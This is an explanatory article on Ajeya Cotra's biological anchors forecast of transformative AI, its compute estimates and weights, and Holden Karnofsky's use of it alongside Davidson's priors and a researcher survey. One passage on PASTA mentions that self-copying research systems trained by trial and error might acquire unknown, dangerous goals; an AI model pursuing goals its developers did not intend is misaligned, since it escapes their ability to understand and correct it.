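# The biological anchors forecast as evidence in public arguments for transformative AI this century

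## The 2020 estimate and the public case it joined

The biological anchors forecast, often shortened to Bio Anchors, estimates when artificial intelligence could transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), released it as a draft report in September 2020. She compared the computation needed to train a very capable AI system with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. She put the chance that transformative AI would arrive by about 2050 at 50%, and by 2100 at roughly 80%.

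Those two numbers became much more widely known than the draft itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, presented them to general readers in 2021 in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, and people often used them to support the claim that AI will probably remake the world within this century. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), called the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and judged its central date no longer plausible. Whether the estimate could support the claims people based on it depends a good deal on how Cotra built it and on what evidence people had before it existed.

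### Dates for advanced AI before 2020

The oldest line of argument about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that matches people at most cognitive work) would arrive went back to the 1990s and to writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, as Cotra recounted in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his AI-risk podcast, AXRP. They estimated the computing power of a human brain, projected the falling price of computers, and expected AGI once a computer that powerful cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put its arrival somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this too early because a computer that could run a brain is useless until somebody finds the program to run on it, and that search also takes computation, possibly a great deal.

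In 2016 Karnofsky wrote in a blog post that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He used "transformative" to mean having an effect on the world comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He based the figure on conversations with the foundation's technical advisers, AI researchers who were also involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. The figure was an informed judgement, with no calculation that outsiders could examine.

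The same year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the answers of 352 people. Collectively, the respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Some respondents were instead asked when machines could take over every occupation, and their answers came out at about 122 years. The two questions describe nearly the same state of affairs, so a gap of more than 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

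Anyone arguing publicly that AI deserved attention could therefore cite either a funder's 10% or the survey. The 10% is enough to justify preparing for a catastrophe but is far from "probably". The survey reached even odds around 2061 but had the wording problem. Neither source gave a reason for its date.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted a model

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a focus area partly because of Karnofsky's 10% estimate. By 2018 and early 2019, it was deciding which causes should receive most of a planned expansion in giving. Relying on what the advisers had said a few years earlier no longer seemed good enough, and Cotra took on the question.

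She told Filan that what mattered was whether there was a compelling case for a probability of transformative AI in the tens of percent within the next 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation would put more money into AI relative to other dangers. It could also spend that money in a more opinionated way, because people would already know the institutions involved and perhaps even the technical designs. If she had found no plausible story for the next 30 years, the foundation would have leaned towards slower work, such as outreach to high-school students, long-term efforts to influence political parties, and broad education in rationality and effective altruism. She said the short-range question mattered for persuasion as well as for decisions, because the foundation would have trouble convincing other people without a worked-out story.

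Open Philanthropy already suspected that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was at least 10% and was acting on that suspicion, so Cotra was checking a position her employer held. This is a reason to examine closely the inputs she had to choose by judgement, though it is not evidence of bias in the arithmetic. The foundation cared most about the years up to the mid-2030s, while Cotra told Filan that the output she trusted most was the median. Public arguments later used the median and the figure for 2100, neither of which had been the foundation's main concern.

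### What the report forecasts

Cotra's report defines transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. Annual growth would rise from around 3% to near 30%, and the economy would double every two and a half years rather than roughly every 25. Cotra told Filan that she wanted a definition that captured the upheaval a philanthropist should care about, without addressing whether the machine has feelings or whether it is one program or many. The definition is slightly broader than AGI, because a system could lack abilities that every competent person has and still qualify if it were superhuman in other areas.

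A growth rate doesn't indicate how large a computer to assume, so Cotra used a narrower stand-in, a "transformative model". This is a single trained system that would bring about that acceleration if it were copied and put to work everywhere. According to the part of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) that covers training costs, a model that appeared in 2020 would have had to double the world economy by about 2024 to qualify. Cotra thought this could happen if the model automated a wide range of jobs, or if it did the hardest parts of science and engineering and so brought forward some other transformative technology.

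In a second substitution, Cotra estimated the year in which the computation to train such a model becomes affordable and treated it as a proxy for the year in which transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that the proxy could err in either direction. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone could afford the single big one, or later if the money and chips were available but suitable training data or simulated environments were not. She thought these errors considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty within the forecasting model itself, whose estimate of the training computation spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

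Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning, published an illustrated guide to the report in 2022. The guide's author suspected that Cotra would have used the same anchors had she defined transformative AI somewhat differently. That seems right, since the tenfold growth rate in her definition isn't used in the calculation. Replacing "transformative AI" with a related term such as "human-level AI" therefore changes the claim that the number is supposed to support without changing the number itself.

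### Pricing the training run

Computation here is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Because the quantities are so large, they are written in the form 1e15, which means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

Cotra started from her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match what a brain does at the same speed. A brain has between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps 1 to 10 FLOP. The central estimate is 1e15 FLOP per second. Many people object that neurons must do more than this, and Cotra allowed for uncertainty of a couple of factors of ten. She then raised the estimate tenfold, to 1e16, because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compared cameras with eyes). A transformative model need not match a human at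 everything, but that only partly offsets the inefficiency.

Running a model is cheap next to training it. Training means adjusting a network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, over and over in response to examples. From the ratios in existing networks Cotra guessed that a model running on 1e16 FLOP per second would have about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than a brain has synapses. From published results on how the need for data grows with size she took a rule under which the number of examples rises a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The training cost is then

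training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

where F is the computation per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, and H is what Cotra called the effective horizon length: how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it is doing well. The last two factors together give the number of examples, and H says how many seconds each example lasts. With F at 1e16, P at 3e14 and H at one year, or about 3e7 seconds, the product is about 2e38 FLOP. Cotra's own median for that case, taken over full probability distributions for every term, is 1e38.

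Cotra was least sure of H, the horizon length. A language model predicting the next word gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about a second. A StarCraft player finds out whether it has won after ten minutes or so. For an animal under natural selection, the feedback takes a lifetime. Cotra regarded everything from one second to several years as plausible, and because H multiplies the whole compute estimate, that range alone spreads the estimate across about eight orders of magnitude.

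Her argument for a long horizon starts from learning speed. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 on about 3,000 years' worth of reading at human pace, yet it was still much less useful than a person at nearly any job that involves language. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning procedure by hand, so training would have to discover one, as evolution did with feedback roughly once a generation. She also described several ways round the problem. Human overseers can reward behaviour that tends to work out well later, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A long decision can often be broken into short steps of reasoning, each of which a model could learn separately. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Some researchers she consulted thought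 that nearly all the training would go into learning to predict what comes next, with little more needed afterwards. She had first favoured the long-horizon view but ended up undecided, and she noted that differing intuitions on this question drove much of the disagreement about dates among the people she talked to.

Cotra split the horizon length into short, medium and long bands instead of choosing a single value, and added three anchors based on other biological quantities.

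| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to about age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 | 30% |
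| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor looks the simplest. A billion seconds at 1e15 FLOP per second comes to 1e24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had already used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft system. Cotra thought this far too optimistic because existing models needed vastly more experience than a person gets, babies come with a head start from evolution, and human products tend to cost much more to manufacture than natural ones. She therefore raised the median by a factor of 1,000, a step she described as somewhat arbitrary. She then reasoned that if a few million dollars of computation could produce a transformative model, some company would surely have done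 it by 2020. So she gave no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP and progressively less than before to amounts between that and 1e27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raised its median to 1e28, and barely changed the anchors that required more computation.

At the other end, the evolution anchor is about 1e16 seconds of animal history multiplied by about 1e25 FLOP per second. The second number comes from assuming that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode worm, that around 1e21 were alive at a time, and that each did 10,000 FLOP per second. Cotra had investigated this anchor least. She expected that engineers could improve on natural selection, which had noisy feedback and far larger populations than engineers with a computing budget would choose. She still left the estimate high, partly to make up for things she had not counted.

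The genome anchor falls between them. It assumes a model that does as much computation per second as a brain, but whose training must set only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in human DNA, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted that anyone could soon design a network with so few parameters for so much computation. She kept the anchor mostly to guess how much of the training would need years-long feedback.

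The weights came from judgement, and their source matters more than any of these derivations. Cotra put the chance that the long-horizon amount or less would suffice at about 80%, and said she could see how somebody else would say a third. She put the chance that even evolution's computation would fall short at 10%, called 25% defensible, and could not see how anyone would defend 50%. She told Filan that most of the criticism she had received concerned the weights, with one reader sure that the lifetime anchor would work and another sure that nothing requiring less computation than evolution would. When she tried giving all the anchors equal weight, the median and the chance within 30 years hardly moved, though the chances for the next five or ten years did. This gives some reassurance about the median, but it is limited because the test used the same six anchors and so did not examine the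 choice of anchors.

### From an amount of computation to a year

All the figures in the table assume the methods of 2020. To reach a date, Cotra let three things change, starting from 2025, and looked for the point at which

largest budget × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 methods ÷ gain from better algorithms

For hardware, she assumed that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, a figure she called optimistic even for a well-run project, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. That gives 4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025. In her forecast, the improvement levels off after roughly six orders of magnitude.

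Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the annual output of the world's largest economy. She took megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as precedents for this ceiling. A later study, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, put 1% of American output in 2021 at $233 billion. After reaching the ceiling, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, which she assumed would grow 3% a year.

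Of the forecast's inputs, later reviewers most criticized its assumptions about algorithmic progress. Cotra started from an OpenAI study, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance at image recognition had fallen 44-fold since 2012. She assumed that the requirement for a transformative model would fall more slowly, halving every two to three years, because researchers had worked directly on reducing the computation for image recognition and seemed less likely to do as well on a task nobody could yet attempt. She also capped the total reduction at between 10-fold and 100,000-fold, with higher caps for the harder anchors.

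This calculation uses the medium-horizon anchor, which has the largest weight, at its median of 3e34 FLOP. It assumes that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, starting in 2025.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | FLOP a developer can afford | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4e17 | 4e26 | 3e34 |
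| 2035 | $32 billion | 6e18 | 2e29 | 2e33 |
| 2045 | about $470 billion | 1e20 | 5e31 | 1.2e32 |
| 2047 | about $500 billion | 1.8e20 | 9e31 | 7e31 |

In 2025 the developer falls short by a factor of 75 million. The three trends together shrink the gap tenfold every two and a half years until around 2042 or 2043, when the budget reaches its ceiling of about $440 billion. After that, each tenfold reduction takes about four years, and the gap closes in 2046. It closes in 2044 if the halving time for algorithms is two years, and in 2048 if it is three.

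The same arithmetic puts the median of the lifetime anchor within reach before 2030, the short-horizon anchor in the later 2030s, the genome anchor a little after 2040 and the long-horizon anchor around 2060. For the evolution anchor, the caps on hardware and algorithms begin to take effect, so the date falls in the last quarter of the century and depends heavily on where the caps are set. Cotra used probability distributions rather than single medians, so these dates only approximate her results, but they show why her overall median falls where it does. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor hold 35% of the weight, and adding half of the medium-horizon share brings the total to 50%. The headline median therefore sits roughly in the middle of the medium-horizon hypothesis, to which she had given 30%.

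They also show how a calculation that is uncertain across 22 orders of magnitude can still produce a date. Because the trends are exponential, a large error in the requirement moves the date by relatively few years. If the true requirement is ten times what Cotra supposed, the crossing in the example comes about four years later. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about seven years, because a higher estimate implies more parameters, and so more data as well as more computation per second. This tolerance for error depends on the trends holding. The forecast is vulnerable if one of them is wrong, because an error in a growth rate compounds every year.

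### The results and their spread

Epoch AI gave the combined distribution from Cotra's preferred inputs as about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2022, repeated the figures for 2031, 2052 and 2100, rounding the last to almost 80%. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 because 2052 would suggest more precision than she thought she had.

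Cotra later recalled that her overall estimate for 2036, the year of Karnofsky's earlier claim, had been roughly 15%. She gave that figure in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the post in which she moved her dates earlier. The model's raw curve is somewhat higher, at close to 20% in 2036 if a straight line is drawn between its values for 2030 and 2050. Cotra had argued that the model overstates the chances in the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could delay progress, and understates them in later years, because researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020 by then. A stated figure a few points below the curve fits with that correction. Both figures are above the 10% that Open Philanthropy had been working with, but not by much.

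The 80% for 2100 depends on how Cotra handled the possibility that every anchor is too low. She gave this a 10% probability and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not come this century, an assumption she called somewhat conservative. The model therefore could not have returned more than 90% for 2100, whatever happened to chips and budgets. Raising the 10% to 25%, which Cotra considered defensible, and keeping everything else the same lowers the figure for 2100 to about 65%. Following her other concession, and giving the long-horizon amount or less a one-in-three chance of being enough, would also lower the published figure, because it would shift a lot of weight onto the evolution anchor, which becomes affordable late in the century if at all. Transformative AI by 2100 remains comfortably more likely than not after the first change, but either change brings the estimate below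 80%.

Cotra published best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast to show readers how far reasonable inputs would move it. She told Filan that her own range was somewhat wider than the model's, to allow for the chance that the model was wrong as a whole. Her uncertainty ran from about 10 years to 80 years. She said people should have been very uncertain before her report and should remain so after it. In her experience, people had tended to say either that AGI would arrive any day now or that it was some 70 years off. She thought her report gave them a reason to consider dates in between, because the anchors described how AGI could require far more computation than running one brain-sized computer and still be within reach in a few decades.

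### The release

On 18 September 2020 Cotra posted the draft to LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI risk, under the title *Draft report on AI timelines*. The short post linked to a folder of Google documents. Cotra wrote that she had put most of her effort into the structure of the framework and that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". She added that she had written most of the text before July and had not fully worked in the comments received since, and she asked for feedback. An accompanying tool let readers see other people's forecasts for various inputs.

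She also asked readers not to "share it widely in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and the report might well contain errors. The header of Cotra's documents contains the same request and an explanation of the unusual form of publication. Open Philanthropy was making the work public to gather criticism, inform thinking within effective altruism and let others build on it, but was holding off on any official publication or blog post for the time being. As worded, the request was a temporary preference about format and did not forbid discussing or citing the estimate. She hoped to avoid the sharing of bare figures such as "50% by 2050", and a long summary that included the assumptions would have respected her request.

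In a long review under the LessWrong post, one reviewer called the report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared its framework to a climate model, rather than to cruder methods such as extending a temperature chart. The reviewer disagreed with Cotra's numbers and thought the training requirement should be substantially lower, but recommended that everyone start from her framework and put in their own values, which is close to what she had asked for.

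The draft spread anyway. A newsletter for AI alignment researchers devoted an issue to it in mid-October. In December, someone named Aaron posted a copy of *Draft report on AI timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He explained in an opening note that he had found the draft well after its release, that he was sharing it with Cotra's permission, and that she might not read the comments.

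## The "Most Important Century" series, 2021

In 2021, Karnofsky took Cotra's estimate, which she had written up for colleagues and critics, to general readers as one step in a much larger argument, an eleven-post series on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that the 21st century could matter more to humanity than any other, most probably because AI would speed up science and economic growth beyond anything people have seen. In the roadmap that opens *The Most Important Century*, a PDF of the whole series, he called the biological anchors framework the main factor in his own forecasts.

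### The argument, and the premise that needed a date

Karnofsky spread the argument over many posts, with charts and thought experiments. In outline it runs:

1. A technologically mature civilisation could settle the galaxy and last for billions of years.
2. If the number of minds producing new ideas suddenly multiplied, science and the economy would speed up so much that such a civilisation could come soon.
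3. AI that did all the human work behind scientific and technological progress would supply those minds.
4. People will more likely than not develop AI of that kind by 2100.
5. Whatever is in charge when this happens, human or not, could fix the character of the civilisation that follows for a very long time.

Therefore there is a good chance that this is the most important century in history, and people alive now can affect how it goes.

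Karnofsky admitted that the argument sounded wild, and wrote that for many years this had been his main reason for doubting it. He replied that the alternatives sound wild too. Someone who expects humanity to take another 100,000 years to settle the galaxy still places people alive today near the very start of a process that lasts billions of years. On his timeline of the galaxy, the gap between that view and his own is less than a pixel wide. He also argued that steady growth is unusual. The world economy could not keep growing at its recent pace for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not contain enough atoms, so he expected growth to stall, collapse or accelerate.

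Cotra's report supports only the premise about 2100. It makes no estimates about space settlement or how long a society's values can last. But the argument needs the 2100 premise to give people alive today a reason to act. Karnofsky granted that if the decisive technology were 500 years away, the present generation would have no special urgency, though the era as a whole would still be extraordinary.

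He later added posts on two weak points in the argument: how fully research must be automated before growth takes off, and whether AI could fix the long-run future in place. A better estimate of when transformative AI will arrive would not help answer either question.

### PASTA in place of transformative AI

Karnofsky kept the term "transformative AI" but defined it more loosely than Cotra had, as AI that would bring people into "a new, qualitatively different future", without specifying a growth rate. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, published on 10 August 2021, gave a concrete example that Karnofsky named PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). The term covers any AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky apologised for the name in a footnote, and a LessWrong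 reader complained that it would make the idea harder to pitch to newcomers.

Karnofsky wanted to set aside the open-ended debate over AGI. His argument didn't require a machine that could match humans at everything, only a narrower one that could do research.

To show that PASTA was at least conceivable with existing methods, he first imagined an AI that plays a game called "cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges scores how much each move helps. He called this wildly impractical, and thought developers would more realistically train separate systems to write papers or criticise designs, then others to judge the results or manage the work. Some would become able to learn a science from textbooks as a student does. At some point, the systems together could do all the research work that had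 required a person.

The explosion in growth comes from a feedback loop. Some human ideas raise output, but the population grows slowly, which limits the number of ideas. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, so more ideas would lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas. Karnofsky thought the same systems might be dangerous, because developers who train by trial and error would know little about what goals a system had picked up.

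None of this changed the forecast's figures, but it did change what they referred to, starting with how demanding the milestone is. Karnofsky drew on several sources that forecast different things, including machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. He noted in a footnote that all of them concern something at least as capable as PASTA, so their probabilities should, if anything, be too low for PASTA. He did not consider this a major issue. His inference is fair as a matter of logic, since a system that can do every job can do research.

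Growth also became a separate step in the argument. Cotra's definition included the acceleration in growth, so her 80% for 2100 formally covers it. A probability for PASTA covers only the automation of research, so a reader must also accept the feedback loop to conclude that the world would be transformed. (Cotra's calculation never used the growth rate, so in practice she had assumed something similar.) One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the step from automation to faster growth, arguing that computers had already taken over much of what scientists once did by hand and that going from 90% to 99% automation might take years at familiar rates of growth. The reader also thought the definitions were too vague for anyone to judge later whether a forecast had come true. Karnofsky agreed that transformative AI was not defined well enough for expert forecasters to work with, but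 thought most people could see what he meant. He believed the speed-up would happen but said he had not tightly proved it.

Karnofsky expected PASTA to emerge from many systems, each with its own purpose and source of revenue, whereas the biological anchors calculation gives the cost of training one enormous model. Like Cotra, he treated this difference as a reason transformative AI might come earlier than she had calculated.

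### The report in lay terms

In August 2021, Karnofsky also published a summary of Cotra's report, which reduces the method to the question of how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when a developer would be able to pay for it.

Karnofsky explained the cost through two quantities. One is the size of the model, which he compared to a digital brain. Cotra counts one parameter as one synapse. GPT-3, the largest language model he considered, had 175 billion parameters, while a mouse has about 1 trillion synapses and a human about 100 trillion. Before 2020, large models were closer in size to a honeybee's brain. He also relayed Cotra's tenfold allowance for the inefficiency of machines.

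The other quantity is the task type, his replacement for Cotra's effective horizon length. He told readers to think of how long a person needs for one try at the task, from a second for telling a cat from a dog to weeks for writing a scientific paper. He also mentioned that Cotra's advisers had disagreed about whether long tasks can be broken into short ones, and gave the example of a model that writes whole essays after being trained only on next sentences. He wrote that technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the report, and that some thought Cotra had made the tasks too long.

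Karnofsky assumed a model ten times the size of a brain and tries lasting days, weeks or months, and put the cost of training at "a million trillion dollars", far more than all the wealth in the world. At Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, that sum buys 1e35 FLOP, which is close to the median of her medium-horizon anchor. At the same price, training would cost about $100 trillion under the short-horizon anchor and about a thousand times Karnofsky's figure under the long-horizon one. A lay reader therefore saw one cost, from near the middle of a range that covers seven orders of magnitude even without the lifetime and evolution anchors. Karnofsky then outlined the trends that would make training on that scale affordable, including budgets of $1 trillion or more.

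Karnofsky reported the forecast's probability of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He wrote that nearly all of the report's approaches make transformative AI this century highly probable. Even the evolution anchor, which he thought very conservative, gives about 50% by 2100. That estimate is a useful check for readers who distrust comparisons with a single brain, but it depends on where Cotra set the caps on hardware and algorithmic progress.

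Karnofsky discussed objections at length. Some critics said that AI only recognises patterns and doesn't understand anything. He replied that he saw no deep difference between understanding and very good pattern recognition, and that these critics had not managed to predict which tasks would be hard for AI. He added that if some breakthrough is needed, the report is too optimistic only if researchers fail to make it over several decades, with plenty of money and talent available. He took more seriously the concern, which Cotra had also raised, that developers might have the computing power but no practical way to give a model a vast number of tries at a task like research.

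On balance, Karnofsky suspected that Cotra's dates were too late, but he kept his own close to hers because he preferred to err on the conservative side. A forum reader pointed out that "conservative" can mean the opposite here, since a cautious person preparing for a danger would assume it was coming early. Karnofsky replied that people who want to raise the priority of a new problem should carry the burden of argument. That rule is reasonable for public debate, but it means his published figures reflect both what he expected and how much he thought it proper to claim.

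### What he told readers about its reliability

Near the top of his summary, Karnofsky wrote that the biological anchors method is complex and needs many uncertain estimates, which makes it both hard to explain and less reliable. He trusted it less than a projection of how COVID-19 would spread, which is simpler, and less than climate modelling, which is also complex but has been worked on by large numbers of experts for decades. Further down he listed the doubtful inputs, from the comparison of models with brains to future budgets, and concluded that nobody should consider the forecasts highly reliable. In a footnote he disclosed that the report was an Open Philanthropy analysis and that he was the organisation's co-CEO. He soon wrote a follow-up for sceptical readers about how much to rely on the estimate.

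He valued the method because people could argue about each assumption separately and later test some of them. He suggested watching whether models grew as fast as Cotra projected and whether they did better or worse than animals with brains of similar size.

Karnofsky's list of doubtful inputs leaves out the disputed weights that Cotra put on the different anchors. He told readers that the report combined several approaches into one view, and that they did not need to know what each approach was. That is sensible in a post for beginners, but someone who relied on it alone would not learn that the 80% probability of transformative AI by 2100 depended on giving only a 10% probability to all the anchors being too low.

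### Three sets of probabilities

In a later post, *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky summarised three of his sources that put probabilities on dates: the 2017 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, Cotra's report, and a study by Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy.

| Source | What has to arrive | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
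| Biological anchors | Transformative AI, in Cotra's sense | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | AGI | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Transformative AI, in his looser sense | over 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |

Karnofsky did not rely on the survey, though it looks like strong independent support. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he called it consistent with his probabilities but potentially not very informative, because respondents had given much later dates when the question changed slightly. One of the inconsistencies he reported from Cotra matters particularly for PASTA. The median answer for when machines could automate AI research was about 2104, more than 40 years after the date for machines that could do every task. Both answers cannot be right, since AI research is a task. Automating research is much closer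 to what Karnofsky was forecasting, but he put the earlier date, for every task, in his table.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, approached the problem from the opposite direction to Cotra. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learned each year only how many researchers and how much computation the field was using, and that nobody had yet built AGI. The report asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

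He began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. When the rule is applied to AGI, each year counts as a trial, and after *n* failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in 2021 and about 20% by 2036. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten years, and neither would have been reasonable to believe at the start of such an ambitious project.

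Davidson's repair was to choose the starting chance with some thought. In the simplest version,

chance of success next year = 1 / (*X* + *n*)

where 1/*X* is the chance of success in the first year. Laplace's rule sets *X* at 2. Davidson's central choice was 300. After 64 failures the chance for 2021 is then 1/364, and multiplying up the yearly chances of failure gives a probability of 1 − 363/379, or about 4%, by 2036. By 2100 it is 1 − 363/443, or about 18%.

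The value of *X* determines most of the result, and Davidson estimated it from the history of other technologies. He gave the most weight to a comparison with ambitious but feasible goals that a serious scientific field is pursuing, which he thought should have at least a 5% chance of success in their first 50 years. He also compared AGI with technologies that transformed work and society. He counted only two such transformations in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and inferred that the probability of AGI by 2036 should be no more than about 9%. His plain-language account, published by Open Philanthropy, includes a comparison with famous mathematical conjectures and how long they took to solve, which gave 6% by 2036 and which he weighted least.

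Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when a field is growing quickly. The number of AI researchers was rising by about 11% a year, compared with a more typical 4% for a research field, and the computation they used was also rising quickly. So Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of research done as a trial, which raised the probability of AGI by 2036 to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computation behind the largest AI system instead raised it to 15%. He gave each of the three ways of counting an initial weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI cannot be built, and arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's table has only these central figures. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

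The method ignores what AI systems can do. Davidson presented the result as a starting point that other evidence should move up or down. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists this omission among the method's weaknesses, along with its insensitivity to small changes in what counts as AGI. The method does work well as a reply to people who think that decades of failure show AGI must be far off. Davidson found that the failures alone could not push the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. To get lower, someone would have to have believed in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or else bring in evidence about current systems.

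Karnofsky discussed Davidson's study under the burden of proof, separately from the two direct estimates. He concluded from it that AI research is young, that investment is rising fast and that transformative AI soon should not come as a great surprise. But even the top of Davidson's range for 2100 is well below 50%, so a reader relying only on his study would consider transformative AI this century a serious possibility but less likely than not.

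### How the overall view relates to the sources

Karnofsky did not say how he weighted or combined the figures. A simple average of the three sources gives about 57% by 2100, from (70 + 80 + 20) ÷ 3, and just under 40% by 2060, if Cotra's probability for that year is slightly over 50%. His own figures were about 67% for 2100 and 50% for 2060, so he leaned towards the survey and the report. If those two count equally, giving Davidson's study around 15% of the weight reproduces his figure for 2100 and gives about 46% for 2060. Such a low weight is defensible because Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point, and averaging treats it as a finished forecast.

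Karnofsky was also somewhat cautious in these figures. His two-thirds probability by 2100 is lower than either direct estimate, and all the estimates except Davidson's central one exceed the 10% minimum he gave for 2036. Where he differed from Cotra, he favoured later dates.

His other sources make a high probability of transformative AI this century easier to accept, but none of them supplies one. He cited a debate about whether any given century is likely to be the most important one, and two Open Philanthropy studies of economic growth. One extrapolated from the long-run history of growth and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The other concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century. He also cited a study of past AI predictions, whose author thought people commonly exaggerate the hype of the 1950s and 1960s. Since Karnofsky doubted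 that the survey was informative and Davidson's study implies a probability below 50%, the word "probably" in his claim about this century came mainly from Cotra.

In 2022 a small team examined the post as part of a Red Team Challenge, an exercise in constructive criticism run by Training for Good. They reread the three sources that gave probabilities by year and asked whether Karnofsky had reported them accurately, whether his own forecast followed from them and whether they were the best available evidence. They found that he had described all three fairly. Their readings differed from his by a few percentage points in places, and they read Cotra's report as giving 18% by 2036, where he had written "more than 10%".

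To test the overall forecast, they fitted smooth probability curves to each source's figures for 2036 and 2100, combined the curves in several ways and judged Karnofsky's numbers consistent with the results. His figure for 2060 fits less well, since he had said about 50% and none of their curves goes above 42%. The method is probably at fault, because a curve fitted to only two of Cotra's points gives at most 41% by 2060, while her own distribution reaches 47% by 2050.

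The team also found that six of the nine main pieces in Karnofsky's table were Open Philanthropy's work. He had disclosed the connection, and the team still thought the selection reasonable, but suggested that he add outside sources, define transformative AI more concretely and tell readers how much weight he had given each source. The team also reported how far Cotra thought a reasonable person could depart from her best guess, with probabilities from about 2% to 45% for 2036 and from about 60% to 90% for 2100. Karnofsky's table gives neither range. The team judged his reporting of the sources and his inference from them favourably, but did not test whether the sources themselves, including Cotra's estimate, were right.

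### The absence of expert agreement

Karnofsky addressed why, if transformative AI was so likely, there was no scientific consensus about it as there is about climate change. He answered that no field studies the question. Forecasting transformative AI involves neuroscience, economics, the history of technology and more, and no job makes anyone an expert in all of them. He did not think AI researchers should settle the matter alone, any more than solar or oil companies should forecast climate change, because building a technology and predicting its course are different skills. He wrote that no consensus contradicted or supported his claims.

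Open Philanthropy had tried to make up for this with outside reviewers. Machine-learning researchers read Cotra's report, economists read the study of explosive growth, and three academics read Davidson's report. Some reviewers disagreed substantially, though Karnofsky thought none had found a report contradicting a clear consensus. He noted that two of the pieces in his table had not been reviewed separately.

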